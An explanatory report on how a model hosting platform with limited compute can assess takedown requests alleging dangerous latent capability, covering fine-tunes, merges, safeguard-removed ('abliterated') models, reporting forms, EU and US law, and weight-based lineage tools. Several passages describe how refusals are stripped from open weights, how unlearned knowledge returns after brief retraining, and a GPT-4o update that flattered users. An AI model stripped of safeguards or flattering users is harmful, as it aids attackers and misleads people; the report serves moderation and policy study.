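# How a Model Hosting Platform with Little Compute Should Assess Claims of Dangerous Latent Capability

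## What a host receives and what it can see

A model hosting platform, or host, stores AI models that other people upload and offers them for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which is also the one researchers and companies use most. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) lists eleven such platforms as of late 2023, including GitHub, which hosts all kinds of software, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. On most of them, anyone can open an account and upload a model with few conditions.

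Hosts receive requests to take models down. Some concern familiar matters such as copyright or sexual images. Others concern an alleged hazardous capability, meaning an ability to give real help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. To answer these, a host has to judge what a stranger could do with a file of several billion numbers, which the host usually did not make and has never run. It does not have the compute to test every upload the way a leading laboratory tests its own models.

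### What people upload

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, which are learned in training and together determine how the model turns an input into an output. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the size of a model with seven billion weights, small by current standards, at roughly 15 gigabytes. Files in safetensors, a common format on Hugging Face, begin with an index that lists each block of numbers by name, shape and position, and the rest of the file is only numbers. A moderator can learn from the index how big the model is and how its layers fit together, but the file contains no sentences to check for objectionable content.

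A base model, also called a parent model, is one from which people make others. Its developer typically trained it from scratch on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), which few can afford to do, and then uploaded it directly. Companies, universities and public institutes all publish this way. Anything people make by altering a base model's weights is a derivative.

The most familiar derivative is the fine-tune, a base model trained further on extra data. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from a notorious 4chan message board. He uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan.

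An adapter stores a change to a model's weights without the model itself. Suppose one block of the base model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. LoRA, the most common type of adapter, leaves the grid unchanged and stores two thin grids, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is the change to add. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original block. To use the adapter, a user also has to fetch the base model, perhaps from another host, and software adds the two together. A host may therefore be asked about a small file whose effects depend on a large one it does not store.

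Merging needs no training at all. The maker of a merge takes two or more models and combines their weights arithmetically, most often models that share a base. In one standard method each new weight is

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

where B is the base model's value, W₁ and W₂ are the values in two fine-tunes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each fine-tune's change to keep. With invented numbers: if B is 0.50, the fine-tunes have 0.54 and 0.48, and both λs are one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.51. Bin Adil and Aamir describe merging as a large and active subculture with its own software.

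Compressed copies are among the most important derivatives in practice. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, at some loss of precision, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. One common setting shrinks the seven-billion-weight model Mistral-7B to 4.4 gigabytes. People usually share these copies in a format called GGUF, which, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, accounts for a large fraction of downloads. The person who compresses and uploads a model often had no part in making it.

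These modifications can be combined. An upload may be a compressed copy of a merge of two fine-tunes, produced by four people who have never been in contact, and it often comes with no record of the models it was derived from.

### Old abilities, missing refusals and new abilities

Someone who calls an upload dangerous may mean that it has a dangerous capability its base model already had, that it no longer refuses to use that capability, or that further training gave it a new one. These claims are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

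*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a broad mass of text. If a derivative can explain how a piece of malware works, the most likely reason is that its base model could too.

Developers then train most models to decline harmful requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without those filters. The trained refusal is part of the weights, and people can undo it by altering them. The result is a safeguard-removed model, which answers requests that the original model declined, without having learned anything new. People can also do this unintentionally.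 Casper and colleagues cite studies in which harmless-looking fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, and they include merging and compression among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

But a host cannot assume that an uploader has added no new ability to a model. Casper and colleagues point to derivatives fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI systems increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. If that is true for laboratories, it is probably true to some degree for a skilled uploader with good data, though uploaders rarely have a laboratory's budget.

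Results on one recent model show how the claims differ. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. It also reports that, in a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. The first result measures ability, while the second measures the absence of refusal. Both describe GLM-5.3 itself, so quoting them in a complaint about a derivative would not show whether the uploader had added any skill. Taking down the derivative would also not remove the ability from GLM-5.3, which the same host may well be offering.

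A latent capability is an ability in a model's weights that does not appear in ordinary use, either because the model refuses or because nobody has prompted or trained it in a way that brings the ability out. The second case is harder to deal with. A refusal at least shows that the model recognised the topic, but a poor answer may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it only needs a better question, more time to reason or a few worked examples.

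Research on "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget a subject, gives some idea of how much knowledge a model can retain undetected. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of further training have consistently been enough to undo the best unlearning methods. Knowledge that returns that fast was presumably never removed, and a test of the "unlearned" model would have missed it.

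By the same reasoning, the difference between latent and added ability is a matter of degree. If a brief fine-tune on a handful of examples produces expert performance, the ability was latent, but if that takes a large body of specialist data, the training supplied it. No agreed number of examples separates the two. Some abilities also depend on information the user provides. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. Under the definition above, that knowledge was not latent in the weights.

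### The scale of hosting

Hugging Face held over 300,000 model repositories (a repository is the page and folder for an upload) in August 2023 and about 2.9 million by July 2026. A security researcher scanned all the public ones on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389 (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The last two figures imply net growth of very roughly 3,000 repositories a day. In that scan, 226,310 repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total, an average of about 11 gigabytes each (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

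Models with their safeguards removed are a small share of this. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, or about one repository in 450. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024.

These counts rest on labels that uploaders chose. They miss models whose safeguards were removed without the uploader advertising it, and they include models tagged to attract downloads, whether or not the removal worked. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, says that the difficulty of finding such models among all the others had held research back. The true number is probably higher than 6,500, but nobody has a good basis for saying by how much. The tag also does not establish a hazardous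 capability, because a small, weak model is still weak without refusals.

### What is visible and what is not

The host sees the files and what the uploader wrote about them: a title, tags, a licence and usually a description, called a model card. It also sees the uploader's account and other uploads, the date of each change, and each repository's public discussion page. It can ask users to accept terms and give contact details before they download, which is called gating.

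The host also has download counts, but these don't show how many people use a model. ThreatDown, a security vendor, found more than 6,000 models self-labelled as having no guardrails and counted 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. Gorwa and Veale noticed in 2023 that the most popular repositories on Hugging Face reported 40 to 60 million downloads in the previous month, but they could not tell whether the figure was cumulative or included automated requests. A single company server that downloads a model each time it restarts could add more to the count than many individual users. A high count is a reason to look at a case sooner, but it is poor evidence of harm.

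A host generally cannot see a model's training data. The uploader may publish the data, describe them or say nothing, and the weights do not contain a list of them. Gorwa and Veale note that a host may therefore learn of a problem inside a model only once people are already using it widely.

Neither the developer nor the host can see what people ask a downloaded model, because it runs on the user's own computer and needs no internet connection. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes the evidence of such use as anecdotal: posts on X, a message in an extremist chat room, advice on a cybercrime forum. A host that also rents out machines to run models, as Hugging Face does, is a partial exception, since that activity happens on equipment it controls.

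A host also cannot recall a model it has released. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users to a harmful degree, it went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. That model has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and no one could withdraw those copies. Taking a model down makes it harder to find but doesn't remove it from the people who already have it.

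### What "little compute" means

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run models. A host has little compute if it can use only a little on each upload. This is true of both a large company with millions of uploads and a volunteer site with a few hundred.

Suppose a quick automated test costs $50 in rented machines and staff time. Running it on 3,000 new repositories a day would cost $150,000 daily, or about $55 million a year, and most of the money would go to testing translation tools, image classifiers and duplicates. Running it once on the 6,500 tagged models would cost $325,000, which a large host could afford. But suppose a serious evaluation, with specialists trying hard to bring out the model's best performance, costs $5,000. Evaluating the same 6,500 models would cost $32.5 million, and the tags would have missed some of the uploads that mattered. A host can therefore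 afford quick tests of many models or serious evaluations of a few, and it has to choose the few before it knows much about them.

Casper and colleagues treat evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem because of the number of models, the variety of their designs, and the constant flow of new ones. They note that hosts like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove uploads that break the hosts' own rules. The tests best suited to latent capability involve fine-tuning a model to see what emerges, and these take especially large amounts of compute.

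A richer owner would ease this problem, but somebody would still have to decide which of several thousand daily uploads to evaluate with the extra compute. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), listed safety and model evaluation among the things that its infrastructure could improve. The purchase has not closed, and the US Justice Department is looking into whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

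### Content and tool at once

A host with more computing power would still face a conceptual difficulty. Social media companies have moderated posts and videos for two decades, and a moderator can at least watch a video. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate because they are two kinds of thing at once.

Language models contain content that they memorised during training. Researchers found that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale compare easily retrievable material to a compressed file, which nobody would treat differently from the original just because it needs unpacking. Models also produce content that doesn't appear in the same form in their training data, such as a biography that combines facts from several sources. A host might not predict such content even if it had the whole dataset.

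A model can also have uses its maker never thought of. When Hugging Face staff debated GPT-4chan, the company's chief executive first proposed keeping it online with more disclaimers and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff later blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which is partly right, since the same model could be used in research on detecting toxic speech.

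Claims of dangerous capability fall on both sides of this line. A memorised laboratory protocol is close to being content. The ability to find a flaw in software that did not exist when the model was trained is not content, and searching for forbidden text would not reveal it. Some laws already blur the distinction. British law on child abuse images covers data "capable of conversion" into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale raise but do not settle the question of when a model counts as equivalent to a picture it could produce: when it comes bundled with the right prompt, when such prompts circulate publicly, or when it merely has the latent ability.

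A host might act on any of three grounds: intended use, realised misuse, or potential use. Intended use is the easiest to establish, since the host can often find it in the title and description, but a careful uploader can defeat the check by writing a bland description. The host can act on realised misuse once it learns of it, but such misuse mostly happens on computers the host cannot observe. Judging potential use means estimating what the model could do and how much harm might follow, which takes foresight and technical judgement. A complaint about latent capability is a claim about potential use, and the host will often have to begin with whatever evidence the complainant has sent.

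## Turning a takedown request into a claim that can be checked

Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face from a menu on the repository's page. According to Hugging Face's help page *Moderation*, the complainant picks one of four reasons (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description, and the report opens as a public discussion. A complainant who writes only that a model is a cyberweapon has completed the form correctly but given the moderator nothing to check. The host has to work out what the complainant is alleging and ask for the evidence needed to check it.

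### Five kinds of allegation

| What the complainant alleges | Evidence that would settle it | Does it take a capability test? |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader markets the model for attacks | The title, description, tags and sample outputs | No |
| Someone removed the model's safeguards | The uploader's own statement, or refusal rates for the upload and its parent | No, at most a test of refusals |
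| Further training gave it a hazardous ability | Scores for the upload and its parent on the same test | Yes, unless someone has already run one |
| It has an ability that ordinary use does not show | A demonstration that the host can repeat | Yes |
| It can produce illegal images | The repository's contents, the uploader's description, and the law in question | Seldom |

A moderator can check an allegation that a model is marketed for attacks by reading the uploader's description. The allegation can be true even if the model is bad at attacks. The uploader can rewrite the description in a minute, so the host should save a dated copy before it contacts anyone.

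A claim that someone removed a model's safeguards is about which requests the model answers, so nobody has to judge whether the answers are correct. The uploader has often already published a refusal rate. Stokel-Walker found one who stated that a derivative of GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure is of little use without the parent model's refusal rate on the same requests. If the parent refused 90% of them, someone clearly removed safeguards, but if it refused 9% (both figures are invented), the upload hardly differs from its parent.

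If a complainant alleges that training added a hazardous ability, the host has to assess what both the model and its parent can do. The allegation is incomplete until the complainant identifies the parent.

No negative result can refute a claim that a model has a hidden ability, because the complainant can always reply that the host did not try hard enough. But the host often has enough compute to repeat a single demonstration, so it should ask what input the complainant used to bring out the ability, or how much further training they did and on what kind of data. If the complainant has no demonstration, the host has only a suspicion, with no evidence for or against it.

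Claims about illegal images sometimes take almost no effort to confirm. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a July 2026 study by the European watchdog AI Forensics, in which seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. The tools were Spaces, applications that people use on Hugging Face's own site, so the host could look at what they did and switch them off. For a model that people download, the sample pictures and the name of the person it depicts may be enough to confirm the claim. Child abuse imagery is an exception because producing a test image may itself be a crime, and the host should pass the report to the authorities.

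One complaint often contains several allegations. A complainant who writes "this is an uncensored GLM-5.3 derivative that writes browser exploits" alleges that the model lacks safeguards and has a hazardous ability, and hints that the uploader added that ability. A moderator can probably confirm the missing safeguards from the description within minutes, and Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 already provide evidence about the ability. Only the hint that the uploader added it would need new evidence, and the host's decision may not depend on that.

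### What a usable request contains

Software security has about thirty years of practice in reporting flaws. Its main convention is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed an equivalent for machine learning models in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024).

The fit is imperfect because a vulnerable program usually breaks in the same way each time someone attacks it, while a model may succeed at a task once in eight attempts. A screenshot of one alarming answer therefore proves little. Organisers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried a stricter procedure. They gave participants a description of a model's intended scope and required statistically valid reports of flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes.

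*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form run by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security flaws, had 53. To identify the model, most forms asked only for its name, although developers said they also needed its version and how the reporter had accessed it. People who file reports wanted short forms, but those who receive them wanted more detail.

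FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has six required fields: the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the time. Everything else is optional, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measures and evidence files. The tool suits a flaw in a single company's product better than a dispute about a derivative model. The required fields do not include the parent model or its results, and Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread from model to model through fine-tuning.

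A host that wants to assess claims about derivatives would therefore add to the template. A complete request about capability would contain:

- The exact version of the file. An uploader can replace a file without changing its name, and one repository may hold a dozen compressed copies that perform differently. Hugging Face records each change under its own identifier, and a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) will show whether two people have examined the same file.
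- The alleged ability, described as a task. "Finds and exploits known flaws in web browsers" is something the host can check, but "dangerous in the wrong hands" isn't.
- The test used, with its version, the number of questions, the attempts allowed for each, and any tools or extra training the model received. The complainant should name the test and leave hazardous questions and answers out of the report.
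- The result beside the parent's, from the same test under the same conditions.
- The rule or law that the complainant thinks the upload breaks.
- A way to reach the complainant, and whether they have published the finding or plan to. Longpre and colleagues heard from recipients that plans to publish are critical for deciding what to handle first, yet only two of the forms they studied asked about them.

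An invented example shows why the parent's result matters so much. Suppose a complainant reports that an upload solved 18 of the 50 tasks in a published hacking test, or 36%. This sounds alarming until someone runs the parent and finds that it solves 17. Treating the tasks as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 50 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 50) ≈ 0.095

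or about 10 percentage points, and the gap here is 2 points. The complainant has shown that the model can solve about a third of these tasks but has given no reason to think that the uploader added anything. If the upload had solved 30 tasks, the gap would be 26 points, about 2.7 standard errors, and the host should take the claim of added ability seriously.

Few complainants can supply all this. Someone who finds a model advertised for ransomware has no reason to benchmark its parent model, and a host that demanded it would lose a good report. FLARE-AI starts with a few yes-or-no questions, and the answers determine what the reporter is asked for next. A host could do the same, requiring only a link and a short explanation for complaints about how a model is marketed, and test results for complaints about what it can do.

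The public discussion page is also a poor place for such evidence. A detailed report on how to bring out a dangerous ability gives readers instructions and advertises the model to the people most likely to misuse it. Hugging Face's content policy also covers the text of the report, according to a clause recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. A host needs a private channel for the technical part, even if it announces publicly that a complaint exists.

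### Purpose and ability in Hugging Face's policy

The Hugging Face content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists the latest successful capture of the policy as 21 October 2026. The two sentences that matter most for cyberattacks, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, prohibit "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and "Content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

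The word "designed" refers to purpose. A general coding model that happens to be good at breaking into computers was not designed for that, while a useless model sold as a hacking tool arguably was. The other sentence is harder to interpret, because a file of weights doesn't attempt anything. The workable reading is that it covers uploads whose makers intend them to produce malicious code. If "generate" covered every model that can write malware on request, Hugging Face would have to remove most capable coding models, including GLM-5.3. Both sentences share a paragraph with bans on cryptomining and spam, which suggests the drafters were thinking mainly about abuse of the platform and its users. Neither sentence sets a level of ability above which a model is unacceptable.

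The policy does cover what an upload could do when the risk is child abuse material or pro-terror material. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate such material, even if the uploader has no intention of doing so. Hugging Face did not include a similar rule for cyberattacks or biological weapons in that clause.

However, ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes a clause that lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks. A host could use such a clause to remove a model for its latent capability alone, but the uploader could not have known in advance where the limit was. The policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, also describes restricted content as "clear violations"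 subject to immediate action, and a disputed benchmark score is rarely a clear violation.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had removed its safeguards and advertised it for offensive cyber use. This was an easy case if models are judged by their purpose. Stokel-Walker then found that the same uploader still offered several other models described as unrestricted. One was another GLM-5.3 derivative with its safeguards removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders' models also remained, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers said it was built for offensive security and claimed to have seen it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

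A distinction between purpose and missing safeguards explains part of this. The uploader's other GLM-5.3 derivative may have had much the same abilities as the removed one, but its title did not mention attacks. If that was Hugging Face's reasoning, the uploader could have kept the removed model online by deleting a few words from its title. The distinction does not explain why models openly advertised for attacks stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported them, or staff had not reached them yet, or the company weighed something it has not disclosed. The removal is weak evidence of what the policy means, since a host that acts on one upload out of thousands may have done so only because it happened to read that complaint.

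People close to the subject disagree about whether missing safeguards should be enough to justify a takedown. The developer of one tool that strips out refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but saw a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. Woodward's point is about marginal risk. To act on it, a host would need a rule against distributing models with their safeguards removed, whatever purpose their uploaders state, and the two sentences on cyberattacks don't contain such a rule.

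### Legal duties in December 2026

A host's policy determines what it may remove, but the law sometimes requires it to remove something and sets rules for how it treats the person who complains.

The main law in the European Union is the Digital Services Act. Eduverse's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services* explains that the Act requires every hosting service to receive and act on notices, including those too small or too simple to count as online platforms. Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, described itself in comments on the Act as a platform hosting models and datasets (Hugging Face, 2023).

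Article 16 of the Act requires a host to give anyone an easy way to report content electronically if they consider it illegal. The host's form must allow for a substantiated explanation, the exact location of the content, the complainant's name and email address, and a statement that they believe in good faith that the report is accurate. Complainants need not identify themselves when they report child sexual abuse. The French company Mistral AI has a reporting form that follows this pattern. The form also asks for the complainant's country so that staff can apply the right law, according to the company's *How can I report harmful or illegal content*.

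Hosts in the EU are generally not liable for illegal content they do not know about, but they lose that protection if they learn of it and fail to act promptly. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a notice gives the host this knowledge only if a diligent host could see from it that the content is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about a stolen photograph may pass that test, but one claiming that a fine-tune has become better at writing exploits almost certainly doesn't, because the host would have to check whether the claim is true and then find a law that makes the model illegal.

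Finding the law may be the harder part. The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to national law and occasionally to other EU laws, as the Commission's executive vice-president Virkkunen (2026) told the European Parliament in January. For cyberattacks, one law that may apply is a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. It requires member states to criminalise distributing a computer program "designed or adapted primarily" for such attacks, where the distributor intends that use. This is again a test of purpose, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as a program.

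After receiving a notice, the host must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". According to *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements*, a legal paper on this phrase, much of its meaning is unsettled, including whether a diligent host must apply its own community standards or only the law, and whether it must consider every member state's law. The Act also requires the host to give the uploader reasons for a removal and a way to contest it.

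The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on providers, the companies or people who develop a model and put it on the market. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer uploads such a model to another company's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's owner. The AI Act also does not change the Digital Services Act's liability rules for hosts.

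Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. If a hypothetical base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁴, far more than almost any hobbyist who uploads fine-tunes could manage. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that removing safeguards takes negligible computing power and so falls well below any such threshold. In one experiment that Gomes cites, compromising a model's safety training cost less than 20 cents. A complainant who argues that an uploader has breached a provider's duties will therefore usually be wrong, even if the upload is dangerous.

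European authorities have so far focused on sexual images. After the AI Forensics study, France's high commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and cited the Digital Services Act and provisions of the AI Act that took effect on 2 August (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing intimate deepfakes, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom allow 48 hours. They want the EU's planned ban on "nudifier" apps to also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

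The American deadline comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, whose duties for platforms began in May 2026. Under the Act, a person shown in an intimate picture published without their consent, or someone acting for them, can ask a platform to remove it. This includes pictures made with AI, so a model host should assume that the Act applies to the sample images on its pages. But the Act covers "intimate visual depictions", which on any ordinary reading does not include a set of weights that could produce one. A complainant can therefore have a model's sample images removed within two days while the model itself stays available for download.

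For most other claims in the United States, the host's position depends on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It is unsettled whether this covers model weights. The argument for coverage is that the uploader provides the file, and the host stores and delivers it as it would a document. The argument against is that the harm usually comes from what the model later produces, which the uploader never wrote. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection. His remark concerned a service that generates the text itself, so it would be more relevant to a model that the host runs on its own machines than to one that it only offers for download.

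Even without Section 230, a host would be liable only if someone showed that hosting the file broke a law or breached a duty of care. The section has never protected anyone from federal criminal law. It does protect services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, so American law gives a host wide freedom to take a model down but rarely requires it to. None of the laws described here sets a level of capability at which a host must remove weights.

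### Who is asking, and why

In late 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing. A co-founder who removed one of them explained that the terms of the software behind it ruled out "political purposes" and that Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models that did essentially the same with the voice of Joe Biden, then US president, were still available. A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site, which it called "regrettable".

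Nothing in 404 Media's account shows that Chinese officials asked for the removals, so it would be premature to conclude that the company was trying to please Beijing. The Biden models may have stayed up because nobody complained about them. That explanation is more innocent, but it should worry a host almost as much. If a host acts only on the complaints it receives, the people who complain most will decide how its rules work in practice, and governments and large companies can complain more than anyone.

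Commercial pressure can have the same effect. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors, and users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). In disputes about capability, a complainant may compete with the model's developer. Anthropic, whose tests produced the best-known figures on GLM-5.3, sells models that compete with it.

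A motive doesn't make a claim false, and a host that dismissed findings from interested parties, such as Anthropic's figure of 12%, would lose most of its expert evidence. Asking for a file version, a named test and the parent model's score lets someone with no stake in the outcome repeat the work. The complainant's identity matters more when the host can't check the evidence, such as a claim to have confidential intelligence about how criminals use a model.

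Before removing an upload, the host can also guard against its own bias by looking for close equivalents, such as the same kind of model depicting another politician or another derivative advertised in the same words, and asking whether the proposed reason would apply to them too. In the Xi case, this would have taken one search. Hugging Face already makes complainants confirm that their information is truthful, and Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024) notes that European law lets platforms act against people who misuse the reporting system. These measures address false and abusive complaints, but they do little about a government that sends accurate complaints only about its critics. A host will notice that pattern only if it records who requested each removal.

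## Finding out what the upload was made from

To check whether an uploader added a dangerous ability, a host has to compare the upload with its parent, the model it was made from. The complainant often doesn't know which model that is, and the uploader usually knows but may not have stated it, so the host may have to search the upload's page and weights. Either search takes so little computing power that the host can do it before deciding whether the case warrants a capability test. Once the host knows the parent, it can look up tests that others have already run.

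### The parent field and its gaps

Uploaders to Hugging Face can name the parent model in the `base_model` field, or several parents if the upload is a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site then infers whether the upload is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy, unless the uploader sets this by hand. Uploaders can leave the field empty or omit the whole model card, since a card is "not a requirement" according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. If they do fill in the field, model-sharing platforms have no mechanism for verifying the entry, according to Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*.

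Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face named a parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir cite that paper for a gap of "more than 60%", but the paper gives that figure for models with no documentation at all. More than 70% name no parent, but that includes some models that were trained from scratch and have none. The share that have a parent and don't name it is therefore lower, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

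A model's card may not name the model it was directly made from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with nothing useful about their origin. A manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half of the remaining models named their direct parent. The others often named only the original base model from which the whole family descends. If someone fine-tunes a hacking model that somebody else made from Llama, and writes "based on Llama", the card is true but leaves out the hacking model, which matters most to the host. Some cards also wrongly list a model as its own parent, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) excludes such entries before tracing any lineage.

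A moderator should still read the card first. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 cases with a known parent, most of them fine-tunes, from a published collection of model cards that lacks the `base_model` field. A simple program listed the model names in each card's text in order of appearance. The list included the right parent in 54.3% of cases, and when it did, that parent was nearly always first. Every model in this test had a parent on record, so its uploader had bothered to document it. The success rate is probably lower for neglected or evasive uploads.

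It also helps a host to note how good the documentary evidence is. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), a study of fingerprints based on models' outputs, graded the evidence for each of its 22 parent–child pairs. Fifteen had a structured record such as a filled-in parent field, six had an explicit statement from the developer, and one had only a matching pair of official releases. A filled-in field is the most explicit kind of evidence, but it can be false, since anyone can type the name of a famous model into it. In June 2024 people showed that a project called Llama3-V, whose name suggests Meta's Llama 3, had copied much of a different model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

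### How modelDNA compares weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative's individual weights stay close to its parent's. Models that different teams trained from scratch do not have this similarity, even if they share a design and have similar abilities. For several years, researchers have used this similarity to detect parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir turned four of the published methods into a free tool, modelDNA, which they released in July 2026. A user enters the name of a repository and gets a verdict in about two minutes, on a laptop without a graphics processor.

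The tool reads the index at the start of the file, works out which bytes it needs, and downloads only those. For a model with seven billion weights, this is 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool can read GGUF files the same way, and needed 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte compressed copy of Mistral-7B. This step is easier for a host, which has the files on its own disks.

The tool takes 32 runs of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each large grid. That makes 524,288 numbers, about 3% of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. A random number generator picks where the runs start, seeded only with a fixed constant, the grid's role in the model and its layer. The tool therefore samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape and can compare them number by number. It stores the result as a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes.

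It then compares the fingerprint with those of 37 well-known base models, using four kinds of evidence:

- Spread curves. The tool calculates the standard deviation of the numbers in each layer's grids and follows it from the first layer to the last. The shape of this curve tends to survive long further training.
- Small vectors. Each layer also has short lists of numbers, such as scaling factors, which the tool reads in full.
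- Direct match. The tool calculates the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, Σxₖyₖ / (√Σxₖ² · √Σyₖ²), which is 1 if two samples are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. The compressed Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.
- Singular values. These describe how strongly a grid stretches its input in each of its main directions. The tool keeps the 32 largest for each layer it samples.

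A logistic formula combines the four similarity scores, s₁ to s₄, into a probability that the upload derives from a given base:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄))

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the constants on artificial families of models. They required b₁ to b₄ to be zero or more, so that greater similarity never lowers the probability. When the tool can't calculate a score, for instance because two models have different shapes, it uses the average score for unrelated models, so that a missing score can't make two models look related.

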